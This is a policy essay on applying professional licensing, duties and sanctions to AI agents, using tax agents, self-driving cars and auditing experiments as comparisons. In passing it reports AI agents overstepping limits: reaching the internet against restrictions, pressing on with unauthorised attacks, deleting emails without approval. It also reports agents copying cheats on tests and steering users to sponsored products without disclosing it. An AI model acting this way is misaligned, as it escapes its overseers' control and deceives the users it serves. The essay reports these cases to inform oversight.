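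Every task in these experiments was a programming problem with one bad test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. It is unknown whether filing agents would pick up bad habits in the same way. They would have plenty of opportunity, because a tax office accepts most returns without examining them. An agent that could read a firm's old files would see many dubious deductions that were, in effect, marked as accepted.

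Rhode complained that lawyers take the character test before they face the pressures of practice. The examiner of an AI agent has less excuse for testing it alone, because she can put it in a team, give it a file full of shortcuts taken by other agents, and see what it does.

### The advantages of examining software

Defenders of AI agents can fairly reply that an agent can be examined more closely than any human applicant. Testers can routinely offer an agent the same bribe a thousand times, with the agent remembering none of the earlier offers, and count how often it accepts. No regulator can do that with a solicitor. After incidents involving its models, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of their work for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. Anthropic found the four known incidents and nothing else as serious.

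Examiners can also rerun an AI agent's decision with one thing changed. Anthropic restarted Opus 4.7 partway through its attack, adding hints that the attack was unauthorised, and the model went ahead much less often. When Mythos 5 was restarted with clearer signs that the internet was real, its behaviour changed little until the evidence was unmistakable. Such tests separate a model that misunderstood its authority from one that disregarded the evidence. A disciplinary tribunal can't rerun a solicitor's decision, so it has to rely on the solicitor's account of what he was thinking.

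The reply is strong, and it is the best reason to think that a fitness test could work better for software than for people. But examining more runs makes up for only some of the weaknesses. Anthropic first reported three of its incidents, which involved six runs, after reviewing 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. A random sample of 30,000 would have missed all six about a quarter of the time. All six also came from exercises built by a single outside company, so an examiner who left out those exercises would have found none of them, however many runs she looked at.

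More tests add little evidence of honesty if the model recognises all of them as tests. The best evidence will probably come from the agent's real work, as it does for brokers, or from test clients it cannot tell apart from real ones. A regulator could have inspectors open ordinary accounts with a provider and ask the agent for things it should refuse.

### Testing the company

Some parts of a fitness test, such as checks on financial soundness, make sense only for the company that provides the agent. Software has no debts or savings, but its provider may have large debts and little savings.

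The financial test also needs to be stricter than the one for a sole practitioner. A human agent mostly makes errors one at a time, but if a fault in an AI filing agent cost $500 on each of 100,000 returns, the claims would total $50 million in one season. Besides showing that it pays its bills, the provider should have to estimate the cost of its worst plausible fault across all its users and show how it would cover it.

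The company's honesty depends partly on its directors' records, which a regulator can check in the usual way, and partly on how the company makes its money. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) warns that developers and providers may steer agents towards their own interests, and that American law has no general requirement to disclose such conflicts. Its example is Amazon's shopping agent, whose users do not learn how it weighs Amazon's products against others. Senator Warner's draft bill would forbid agents to benefit their providers at users' expense.

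The examiner can run the same purchase twice, once with a commission on one of the products and once without, and see whether the agent's choice changes. This is another test she could not give a human broker. She needs to know about the commissions to run it, so the provider should have to disclose all of them when it applies for registration.

The closest precedent for testing a company in this way is Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which lets a minister authorise a self-driving vehicle if it can travel safely and legally without a human monitoring it. The minister judges this for particular places and circumstances, so a car might qualify for motorways but not for city streets. The Act also requires the government's safety principles to aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

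Every authorised vehicle must also have a company or person responsible for it at all times, called the "authorised self-driving entity" in the Act. The minister must set requirements designed to ensure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that this entity is "of good repute", "of good financial standing" and capable of competently meeting the authorisation's demands. These are the three parts of the fit-and-proper test in slightly different words. The government must aim for the same three things if it licenses companies to oversee journeys with nobody in charge inside the vehicle.

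The Act also deals sensibly with two problems that registers of AI agents face. An authorisation can cover every vehicle of a type if the minister's assessment would hold equally for all of them, so nobody has to examine each car. The entity has general responsibility for ensuring that its vehicles continue to pass the self-driving test, so it cannot rely on the old result after changing the software.

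Nobody yet knows how the requirements will work in practice, because this part of the Act did not take effect when Parliament passed it and needs detailed rules. Gardner (2026), a solicitor, wrote in January that the Department for Transport was still taking evidence on how to approve and authorise vehicles. Driving is easier to judge than tax work, because crashes are hard to miss and there are good statistics on how often human drivers have them. Before a minister could require filing agents to match a careful and competent tax agent, somebody would have to measure how often careful tax agents get returns wrong.

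### Who should do the testing?

A provider knows its agent best but also has the strongest reason to pass it. It could hire an outside tester, but a tester who wants to keep the contract has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic has asked METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate its incidents independently, with wide access to records and staff. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and both sides must consent to extend it. Anthropic intends to give METR as long as it needs, but a less willing company could sign the same agreement and refuse to extend it once the investigators began asking uncomfortable questions.

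The best evidence on the effects of this conflict of interest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the most polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly report from an environmental auditor they choose and pay. Plants often paid less for an audit than it would have cost to take the measurements, even though the rules looked strict. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports.

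*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the state's regulator, that tested an alternative on 473 plants. Half the plants, chosen at random, carried on as before. The other half had to use an auditor whom the researchers assigned at random. A central fund paid these auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit. Independent engineers repeated a fifth of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on the accuracy of their readings.

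Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported that a plant met the pollution standard. Many of the invented readings fell just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report compliance falsely. In response, the plants cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest ones.

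Some auditors worked for plants in both groups at the same time, and they reported more truthfully for the plants under the new rules. The regulator could not have used a character test to decide which of these auditors to trust, because the same people were honest or dishonest depending on who paid them.

The new rules were introduced together, so the experiment can't show whether random assignment, the central fund, the repeat visits or the accuracy bonus had the largest effect. Testing an AI agent also takes more judgement than measuring smoke. But a regulator could copy all the rules without knowing which matters most. It could charge every provider a levy, assign testers at random, pay them a fixed fee and repeat a fifth of their tests.

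Tests should be easier to repeat for software than for chimneys, since a second tester can give the same tasks to the same version. The provider would have to keep that version available, and the testers would have to keep the tasks secret so that no developer could train a model on them. Testers should also sometimes pose as ordinary customers, because a provider could otherwise give them a more careful agent than the one the café owner gets.

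## Which professional duties could an AI agent be held to?

A tax agent must pass the fitness test before joining the register, and from then on the code of conduct applies to every return the agent prepares. Many duties in professional codes come from the general law of agency, which covers anyone who acts for someone else. It requires them to follow the client's instructions, put the client's interests first, disclose conflicts of interest, take care, keep the client's confidences, keep records, and get the client's consent before handing the work to others. The codes also require professionals to refuse to help a client break the law.

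### Can software owe a duty?

Legally, an AI agent is not an agent. Under the American *Restatement*, only an individual, an organisation with legal capacity or a government body can be one. Desai and Riedl (2026) add in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that an agent must consent to the relationship, which software cannot do. The law also relies on human agents' fear of losing their pay or being sued, which software lacks.

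Desai and Riedl use agency law as a list of harms that engineers should design software to avoid. They think software is in some ways easier to control than people, because a shop or payment service can reject any request that lacks the right credentials. Kolt uses the same law to identify problems that AI agents share with human agents, but has less confidence in the remedies. The incidents of 2026, in which models worked around restrictions, suggest that technical limits are less secure than Desai and Riedl hoped.

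The usual reply to the legal objection is that a company can bear the duties. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot, which had promised a customer a refund the airline did not offer, was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. But that chatbot spoke for the airline, whereas the café owner's agent is supposed to act for her. In an August 2026 brief for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that American courts would find a duty of loyalty to users in existing common law, because agency law requires the principal to control the agent directly. They want Congress to impose the duty on both developers and providers.

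British law has a similar gap. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, point out that liability often depends on what someone knew or intended, but a person who deploys an AI agent may not know what it will do. They suggest that the law could require agents to act in their users' best interests.

A statute of this kind would still have to define compliance. Engineers can build some duties into an agent and test whether it follows them, but other duties concern the provider's contracts and accounts, which no test of the software would reveal.

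### Following instructions

A human agent must obey the client's lawful instructions and stay within the authority the client gave. Instructions never cover everything, so the agent must interpret them as the client would reasonably want, and sometimes ask. In an example from Desai and Riedl, a manager tells her assistant to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, then picks up the phone. The assistant chooses FedEx at $150, although UPS would have cost $100 and the postal service $75. He probably had the authority to choose FedEx, because she stressed the urgency and set no price limit.

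Explicit limits, such as a maximum price, are easy to build into software, and a breach shows up in the records. People can also see that a breach is wrong without debating how to interpret the instruction. In February 2026, a security researcher at Meta reported that her agent, which ran on the open-source program OpenClaw, had deleted emails after she told it to suggest deletions and wait for her approval.

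Implied limits are harder. A *Washington Post* reporter found that OpenAI's Operator agent had spent $31.43 on a dozen eggs, including delivery, without consulting him. OpenAI had designed it to ask before any significant action, but someone has to decide whether a purchase like this is significant. Desai and Riedl suggest that an agent should explain any irreversible step before taking it, so that the user can add a price limit. They also warn that the reasons a model gives may not be the ones that produced its choice.

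*Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) describes a second safeguard for shopping agents. The agent can go through five stages, from recommending a product to buying it, and is instructed to complete the purchase without bothering the shopper unless it has to. A second, cheaper model reads only what the shopper said she cared about and the product information. If it finds insufficient grounds for buying, the agent may go no further than asking her to confirm. The second model never sees the instruction to complete the purchase, so that instruction cannot influence it.

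This duty mostly concerns the agent's design, but a provider could switch the safeguard off to make its product seem faster. An inspector could test the version customers use by having it make the same purchase under slightly different instructions and checking when it stops to ask.

### Why a provider paid by sellers has a conflict

The duty of loyalty requires an agent to act for the client's benefit in everything connected with the work. Under the *Restatement*, the agent may not profit from a transaction made for the client, support the other side, compete with the client, or use the client's confidential information for himself or others. Kolt argues that an AI agent can fail its user without pursuing any interest of its own, because the company that built it has interests other than the user's.

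Suppose the café owner asks an agent to buy a coffee grinder, and two models suit her equally well. One costs $400 and earns the agent's provider nothing, while the other costs $480 and earns it a 10 per cent commission. If the agent buys the second, she pays $80 more than she needed to and the provider gains $48. She might leave if she found out, but she sees only a grinder that works. The provider therefore risks little by steering her, as long as it isn't too obvious about it.

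Having both sellers pay the same commission would not entirely remove the conflict. If both paid 10 per cent, the provider would still earn $8 more from the expensive grinder. If both paid a flat $20, the provider would have no reason to prefer either grinder, but it would still earn nothing by telling her she could repair the old one.

Amazon has a more complicated conflict of interest. In April 2025 it introduced "Buy for Me", an agent that buys products from other companies' websites without the shopper leaving Amazon's app. In May 2026 it combined this with other functions in "Alexa for Shopping", which draws on a user's purchases, preferences and audio data. Genasci Smith and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent can give shoppers more choice. But Amazon benefits from keeping them in its app, learns what they buy from its competitors, and has a reason to favour its advertisers. These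 incentives don't show that Amazon has steered anyone.

### Experiments with divided loyalties

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test of how models handle such conflicts. Wu and colleagues asked 23 models to recommend one of two flights. One was nearly twice as expensive, but the company running the agent earned a commission on it. In instructions that a real customer would not see, the company suggested that the model prioritize sponsoring airlines. Wu and colleagues chose those airlines at random in each trial so that a model's bias for or against an airline would not distort the result. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning level and type of customer.

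Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50 per cent for GPT-5.1, 37 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro and 28 per cent for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight 64 per cent of the time to customers whose requests suggested they were well off and 49 per cent of the time to poorer customers.

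In other tests, the models came closer to disobeying the customer. When a customer asked to buy from a specific airline that was not a sponsor, every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative, and GPT-5.1 did so about nine times in ten. The models rarely lied about the flights, although Grok 4.1 nearly always described the sponsored one more favourably. When the sponsor was a predatory lender, GPT-5.1 recommended it in 71 per cent of trials.

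The travel blog View from the Wing, in *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, objected that the models had merely followed instructions and that the cheapest flight is not always the best. Both points have some force, since the experiment does not show that any chatbot on the market steers its users, and a wealthy traveller may well prefer a better airline. However, the instruction was only a suggestion, and five models mostly declined to follow it. The result matters for a register because a provider can change whose interests an agent serves by adding a sentence that the client never reads. Certifying the underlying model as loyal would therefore be nearly useless.

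Customers can protect themselves if they know what to ask. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated four of the experiments on 12 models and found that a 30-token request from the user (tokens are words or parts of words) removed every model's preference for sponsored products, except when those products were harmful. But a register exists mainly for clients who don't know what to ask. A provider could add the same request to every conversation, and a regulator could require providers to do so.

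These experiments all measured what models recommend. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) instead examined how people respond, in experiments with 2,012 participants who chose eBooks. Some used a search page that placed sponsored books near the top, some saw sponsored books first in a chatbot's neutral list, and others talked to a chatbot that actively promoted them. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) reports that active persuasion led far more people to choose a sponsored book than search placement did. Participants could then keep their book or take a dollar instead, and the groups did not differ significantly in how many kept it. The persuaded participants may have been happy with their books, but the dollar offer is a crude measure of regret, and a novel is easier for people to judge than a product like a pension.

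Sellers and marketplaces can influence an agent. In a simulated shop, *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* found that a "Sponsored" tag made agents less likely to choose a product, while an "Overall Pick" tag made them much more likely to. A shop could easily mislead such agents by selling the "Overall Pick" tag.

### What loyalty would require

"Act in the user's best interests" is too vague for an engineer to test. A narrower rule is that a payment to the provider must not change what the agent recommends. An engineer could check this by repeating the fitness test's paired purchases with and without a commission. Desai and Riedl think avoiding conflicts in commercial transactions may be a clear enough goal for companies to design for and show they have met. They suggest that a law could protect companies that pass rigorous tests.

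Their example also shows why a spending limit is not enough. A user asks for a record player under $450, and the agent buys one for $350 because its provider has a deal with the seller, although another shop sells the same model for $300. The agent stayed within the limit, but its user paid $50 more than necessary.

Some companies may object that they cannot guarantee how their models behave. The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* replies that this would be a reason not to release the agents rather than a reason to leave them unregulated. That goes a little too far, since nobody can guarantee a solicitor's loyalty either. The law instead restricts the payments and relationships that would tempt a solicitor to be disloyal, and a regulator can place the same restrictions on a provider without understanding its model.

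Kolt discusses another option: presuming that an agent was disloyal unless its actions can be shown to have promoted the user's interests. This puts the burden of proof on the side that has the records. It would be excessive for small purchases, such as a packet of coffee, but reasonable for a loan or an investment.

Genasci Smith and colleagues would limit the duty to what an agent does with its user's authority. They model this on the *Employee Retirement Income Security Act* of 1974, which treats people who run American pension plans as fiduciaries only "to the extent" that they perform certain functions. They would forbid providers to steer users in ways that materially harm them, and would require disclosure of conflicts of interest, limits on the use of data, and consent before certain high-stakes actions. They would start with regulated sectors such as health and finance, so Amazon's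 shopping agent, their main example, might not be covered at first.

Users would find it hard to enforce the duty themselves because they cannot see the breach and each typically loses too little to justify a lawsuit. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore also want providers to report harmful incidents, including major departures from a user's instructions, to the Federal Trade Commission. Reporting would help with deleted emails, but a provider that deliberately steers customers will not report itself, so the regulator also needs to run tests.

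### Disclosing the conflict

A human agent must tell his client facts that he has reason to think she would want to know, including his own conflicts of interest. Kolt points out that this rule is hard to apply to software because researchers cannot reliably establish what a model "knows". A duty to disclose commissions avoids this problem because the provider signed the commission contracts, so the duty can bind the provider regardless of what the model "knows".

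A useful disclosure would come before the purchase and give an amount. For instance, the agent could tell the café owner that the provider earns $48 on one grinder and nothing on the other. An inspector could compare the provider's contracts with what its agent told customers.

AI agents need a separate test of whether they disclose sponsorship. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, Claude 4.5 Opus was among the models least likely to recommend the sponsored flight, but it did not disclose that a recommendation was sponsored in 98 per cent of the cases counted. GPT-5.1 did not disclose this in 89 per cent. The customers had not asked about sponsorship, but a human agent must disclose it without being asked.

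Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, which introduces a report by Sally Hubbard, argues that policymakers must ensure either that agents work for users or that users understand when an agent works for a company. The second option is much weaker, because a shopper who reads "we may earn a commission" does not see which products the agent rejected. If she has let the agent buy without asking her, she may not read the notice at all.

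Even a prominent notice can leave out part of a seller's influence. *Selective Elicitation* examines whether an agent could favour a seller through the questions it asks. An agent might ask a customer about screen size, where the sponsored television does well, but not about her games console. Its recommendation would then be honest given her answers. The paper tested this on simulated shoppers, so it does not show how often it would work on people, but inspectors should still read the questions as well as the answers.

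### Taking reasonable care

An agent must show the care, competence and diligence normal for the work, and more if the agent has special skills. A provider that advertises an expert tax agent should therefore have to meet an expert's standard, regardless of any disclaimer about errors in its terms of service.

An AI agent's diligence depends partly on its settings. In *Does Rank Still Matter?*, Wadi and Ma (2026) found that AI agents look at more products than human shoppers do, but tend to skip those in the middle of a list. A product's position affected the agents' final choice mainly when the model was set to low reasoning effort. High effort usually uses more of the provider's computing time, so the provider is tempted to set it low, much as a tax agent is tempted to skim invoices to get through more clients.

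A regulator could require providers to record the effort setting for each task, then rerun a sample of tasks at a higher setting. If the reruns often produced better answers, the provider had been saving money by giving clients worse work. The duty has to bind the provider, because how carefully the same model works depends on how much the provider spends.

### Keeping confidences

Under agency law, a lawyer who trades shares on a client's confidential information breaches his duty even if the client loses nothing. Genasci Smith and colleagues would apply the same principle to data that AI agents collect. A provider could use the café owner's invoices to prepare her tax return, but would need her informed consent to use them for advertising or to train a model. A regulator couldn't detect a breach by talking to the agent, so it would have to inspect the provider's data systems.

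The agent can also give away its client's secrets while it works. Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, gave a buyer's agent a verbal description of its customer and had it talk to a seller. From the dialogue alone, the seller's side could infer almost exactly how much the customer would pay. If one customer would pay $100 more than another, the seller's estimate rose by nearly $100. An agent that plays the part of a prosperous café owner seems to reveal her budget by the way it shops, even if it never states a figure.

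To separate the leak from simple disobedience, Alavi and Nozari compared it with a condition in which the agent was given a numerical budget and told to keep it confidential. They concluded that the leak came from delegation itself and that better instructions could not stop it. The remedy is to change the agent's structure, though the agent would then match products to the customer somewhat less well. A provider might, for instance, keep most of the customer's profile away from the part of the agent that talks to sellers. Testers could check for leaks by asking a second model to guess customers' budgets from the transcripts.

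### Records and subagents

A human agent must keep accounts and hold the client's property separately from his own. He may normally appoint a subagent only if he reasonably believes the client consents, or in an emergency when he can't reach her. He remains responsible to the client for what the subagent does.

*From Product-Centred Retrieval to Experience-Led Commerce* (2026), a set of design principles for online fashion shops, proposes a rule that would serve both duties. In every request, an agent should state whom it acts for, what it may do and which version of the product information it relied on, and each request should produce a traceable receipt. An inspector could compare a sample of receipts with shops' records and treat missing receipts as a breach.

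Meaningful consent is harder to obtain. An agent may start dozens of subagents in a minute, and no user wants to approve each one. A general clause in the terms of service would cover them all without informing her about any of them. A sensible compromise is to let an agent freely use copies of itself that have no more authority than it does, but require it to ask the user before giving her data or money to another company's agent. Kolt also asks whether an AI agent should be able to hire people. The risks are much the same, so the same rule could apply.

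The technical standards leave many decisions to the provider. The Model Context Protocol, which many agents use to connect to outside tools and data, makes authorisation optional, according to Genasci Smith and colleagues. A register could make it compulsory. The provider should also answer to the user for every subagent its agent appoints, just as a human agent answers for the subagents they appoint.

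### The delivery van that may not be one

Suppose the café owner tells a tax-filing agent to deduct the cost of a new delivery van. The agent has read her invoices, and the only vehicle among them is a two-seat sports car. Her sales records show no deliveries. She insists the car is a van and tells the agent to file.

A registered Australian tax agent could not simply do as his client asked. Besides his duty of reasonable care, the obligations added to the code in 2024 forbid him to prepare a statement for the tax office that he knows, or ought reasonably to know, is false in an important respect. He would have to ask her about the invoice, and if the dealer had sent the wrong one, she could show him the right one. If she had no explanation, he would have to leave the deduction out. She could not release him from this duty, just as a lawyer's client cannot release the lawyer from the duty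 not to mislead a court.

Circular 230, the US rules for tax practitioners, lets them rely in good faith on what clients tell them, but requires reasonable enquiries when the information seems wrong, inconsistent or incomplete. If the sports car's invoice had not been in the file, the practitioner could probably have accepted his client's word.

AI companies publish rules for their models' behaviour, but these are much more general. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec set out a chain of command in which OpenAI's rules came first, then instructions from the business using the model, then those from the user. Desai and Riedl see a problem for loyalty, because the business can give secret instructions that conflict with the user's interests. One of the Model Spec's examples of proper behaviour is a shop's AI assistant steering a customer away from competitors' products. Desai and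 Riedl conclude that this assistant would legally be the shop's agent, not the customer's.

In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, as it explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, and the others include honesty and harm minimisation. Within boundaries set by OpenAI, instructions are ordinarily the clearest signal of what people want. In the case of the van, the café owner's instruction is clear, so what the agent should do depends on the other values and the boundaries.

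Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude comes closer to a professional code. It asks Claude to consider what a highly ethical and competent professional would do in its position, which includes following relevant laws and not deceiving third parties on a client's behalf. The tax office is a third party, so Claude should refuse to enter a deduction it knows is false. But the constitution does not specify how much doubt about an invoice should stop Claude from filing a return, so a tax regulator would have to write that rule.

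The rules for human agents and AI agents differ most after a return is filed. An Australian agent who discovers that a return he prepared was false must advise the client to correct it. In serious cases, he may also have to stop acting for the client and tell the Board or the tax office. An American practitioner must tell the client about the error and its consequences, but Circular 230 does not require him to tell the IRS. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude was to rule out, for the time being, reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation, which is closer to the American position.

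There is a good statistical reason for that caution. Suppose one deduction in 100 is false, and an agent correctly questions 90 per cent of the false ones but also 5 per cent of the honest ones. Among 100,000 deductions, it would question 900 false claims and 4,950 honest ones, so about five out of six claims it questioned would be honest. Asking the users for an explanation would be a small nuisance to them, but reporting them all to the tax office would seriously harm the honest ones and be of little use to investigators.

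The agent's part of the duty is therefore to notice contradictions in the file, ask the user about them, and leave out any claim the user can't explain. Inspectors could test this with pairs of tax files that are identical except for one incriminating invoice. They should count both how often the agent catches false claims and how often it challenges honest ones, because an agent could avoid filing false claims by refusing every deduction.

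The provider should make sure that its instructions don't tell the agent to stop asking, and that the user can't get round a refusal by starting again. A human tax agent would remember the sports car, but the café owner could delete the invoice, open a new conversation with the AI agent and describe the vehicle as a van, and the new instance would have no reason to doubt her. The provider would still have records of both conversations. A code of conduct should treat the provider as knowing what they contain about the same return, and require it to pass the unanswered question on to the next instance.

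## Would suspension or removal work, and who would compensate the client?

Suppose the provider breaks that rule. Its filing agent lets clients avoid awkward questions by starting a new conversation, and thousands of false deductions reach the tax office. If a human agent did this, the Tax Practitioners Board could impose anything from a caution to a ten-year ban. Those sanctions work on people who want to keep practising, but an AI filing agent has no career to lose. A regulator therefore has to work out what each sanction achieves before copying it for AI agents.

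### What a sanction is for

A sanction may deter the offender and his colleagues, stop him from repeating the misconduct, warn clients and other practitioners, and maintain public trust in the profession. Striking off a dishonest solicitor does all of this at once. With an AI agent, a regulator may need a different measure for each purpose.

Penalties have to deter the provider, which may have far more to gain from misconduct than a sole practitioner. A provider that earned an extra $8 each time it steered a customer to a more expensive coffee grinder would gain $80 million over 10 million purchases. If a regulator had a one-in-four chance of catching it, the penalty would have to exceed $320 million before steering lost money on average. The $187 million Schwab paid would fall well short, and DoNotPay's $193,000 would be trivial. Removal is a bigger threat than most fines, but only if the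 provider believes the regulator would carry it out.

Warnings may be more useful among AI agents than among people. If a regulator publishes a fault in one filing agent, every provider that rents the same model can test for it that day, whereas other firms learn little about their own staff when a tribunal strikes off a solicitor for theft. The warning has to reach the providers, though, because Vaid's experiments give little reason to expect agents to learn from one another's punishment.

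Public trust is harder to restore. A provider could announce that it had retired the offending version but keep the managers who wrote its instructions. In *Bolton*, Bingham wanted clients to be able to trust anyone who held the title of solicitor. On a register of AI agents, the provider would hold the title, so a regulator dealing with dishonesty should find out who at the company knew about it.

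### Correcting every copy at once

Repeat offences are easier to prevent in software than in a financial adviser who keeps offending, whose habits a regulator cannot directly change. The regulator can order a provider to correct its agent, and the correction then reaches every copy.

Driverless cars provide some evidence of how well this works. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes a crash in October 2021, when a Pony.AI test car hit a road divider and a sign. Tiny rounding errors had caused its driving software to shut down. Pony.AI corrected the code, and the federal safety regulator accepted that the three affected cars did not have to leave the road permanently.

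Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles in November for two faults. Some cars had failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand, and others had entered closed freeway lanes. Waymo had corrected one of the faults with new software before it filed the recall notice.

The closed-lane problem proved much harder to fix. FOX Business' *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones* reports that Waymo had already recalled 3,871 vehicles in June, after 13 incidents in which cars entered freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving while its engineers looked for the cause. But Rivers counts 11 more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, and at the end of November Waymo still had no remedy except keeping the cars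 off freeways. A company must understand a fault before it can correct every copy at once, and all the copies have the fault in the meantime.

### Ten thousand errors and five million clients

When the Tax Practitioners Board removes a human practitioner, it disrupts about 500 clients on average. Suppose an AI filing service had five million Australian clients and the Board removed it in the middle of the tax season. The 47,064 registered tax agents, some of which are companies, would each have to take on about 106 more clients. At an hour per return, that is nearly three weeks of extra full-time work. Many people would file late or prepare their own returns, and some would do it worse than the software.

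A regulator can also misjudge an agent by looking only at its number of errors. An agent that makes one serious error in 10,000 transactions may well be more careful than most people. If it handles 100 million transactions a year, it will still make 10,000 such errors, or about 27 a day, which is enough to attract regular press coverage. If its clients would otherwise rely on people who make one error in 1,000, removing it would add 90,000 errors a year. The regulator therefore needs to know the error rates of both the agent and the alternatives.

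Waymo raises the same difficulty. Rivers cites the company's claim that its cars have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If that is even roughly right, taking the whole fleet off the road because some cars entered closed lanes could lead to more injuries, since passengers would go back to cars with human drivers.

A regulator therefore has good reasons to hesitate before removing a large provider, and the provider will know it. A start-up with 2,000 users could lose its registration for conduct that would bring a company with 20 million users only a warning letter. This is unfair to the start-up, and it weakens deterrence where the potential harm is greatest. To avoid this, a regulator needs to have measures short of removal in place before any provider grows too large to remove.

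### What California did about Cruise and Waymo

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has faced a version of this problem. It issues permits to companies that each use much the same software to drive their whole fleet.

In August 2023, days after the robotaxi company Cruise won approval for round-the-clock commercial service, its cars blocked emergency responders, froze at intersections and were involved in a collision with a fire engine. The California State Assembly explains that the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit at the time. The DMV thought either step too drastic, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily.

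On 2 October a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet while trying to pull over. Three weeks later the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial service. The *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists reasons that include unsafe vehicles and the misrepresentation of safety information. According to the suspension order, Cruise had failed to disclose the attempt to pull over at a meeting the day after the crash, which made it harder for the department to judge whether the cars were safe.

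The suspension was indefinite, but Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver. Days later, Cruise stopped driverless operations everywhere to "earn public trust", as Hull and Welch (2023) reported in *GM’s Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles*. Cruise never regained its driverless permit, and its owner, General Motors, eventually stopped funding it.

The DMV has since gained more options. *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (California DMV, 2026) describes rules that let the department limit a company's fleet size, restrict the places, speeds and weather in which its cars drive, or require a human in the car. A company that wants a restriction lifted must submit data showing how it has dealt with the problem.

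The DMV used these powers on 11 November 2026 to bar Waymo from driverless operation on the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that three Waymo cars had just entered a construction closure near Burlingame, and that another had apparently tried to get past a traffic break run by the highway patrol. The bar will last until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. Although California's order did not apply outside the state, Waymo then stopped freeway driving in all five areas where it had offered it, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

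City rides continued, so most passengers kept their service. Waymo was making more than a million trips a month in California by September 2025, and a full suspension would have ended all of them. The narrower power may also have helped the DMV act quickly, since it issued the order two days after the last closed-lane incident. But a regulator with gentler options can wait too long. Waymo had restricted its cars and made corrections after similar incidents in May, but the fault came back.

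Cruise's lack of candor may not fully explain why it lost its permit while Waymo, which was candid, kept most of its business. Cruise's car had also seriously harmed someone, whereas Waymo reported no injuries from the closed lanes, and in 2023 the DMV had no power to impose a partial ban. Still, the DMV explicitly relied on misrepresentation in Cruise's case. Discipline for misleading the regulator is the part of professional discipline that transfers most easily to AI providers, because a regulator depends on the company for most of what it knows about the software.

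### Restricting an agent, or going back a version

A tax regulator could adapt most of California's restrictions on self-driving cars. It could bar a filing agent from returns that involve trusts or foreign income (the equivalent of keeping cars off freeways), stop the provider from taking new clients (capping the fleet), or make a registered human approve each return (requiring a safety driver).

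A restriction on a tax agent's work is less clear-cut than a ban on driving on freeways. A general-purpose agent barred from trust work might still give advice about a trust during a conversation about invoices, or a persistent client might persuade it to. The provider should therefore enforce the restriction outside the model, for example with software that blocks any return containing the trust schedule. This would prevent the agent from lodging those returns, but it could still give advice about trusts.

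If an update caused the fault, the provider can go back to the previous version. In the boiler case, that would have made the shopping agent ask for confirmation as often as it did before the update. This works only if someone has kept the old version running. A provider that rents its model depends on the developer for that, and the old version may have security holes that the update was meant to fix.

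Adoni (2026), in *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent*, reports that Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, thinks humans can't realistically review each action at the speed of agentic trading. The Bank is instead considering kill switches and circuit breakers, which exchanges already use for trading algorithms.

Stopping an agent does not undo what it has done. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, which the American broker wrote for employees testing an unreleased trading agent, warns that disabling the agent will not cancel orders it has already submitted. Stopping a filing agent at noon might leave thousands of returns half finished before a midnight deadline. A regulator would want a list of unfinished work from the provider before stopping an agent, unless the harm was too urgent to wait.

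If a provider is removed, its clients need to move their work to another one. When the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) closes a law firm, it collects the files in boxes. An AI provider could transfer records electronically in a day, but only if it already keeps them in a format that others can read and if clients can move their permissions as well as their data. A regulator could require each provider to demonstrate such a transfer once a year with a few hundred volunteers.

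A client's new provider may have the same fault as the old one. Adoni found that nine of ten major brokers and trading platforms that let customers connect AI agents allow Anthropic's Claude, though that doesn't show how many customers use it. If the fault were in a popular model, moving clients between providers could achieve very little.

### Coming back under another name

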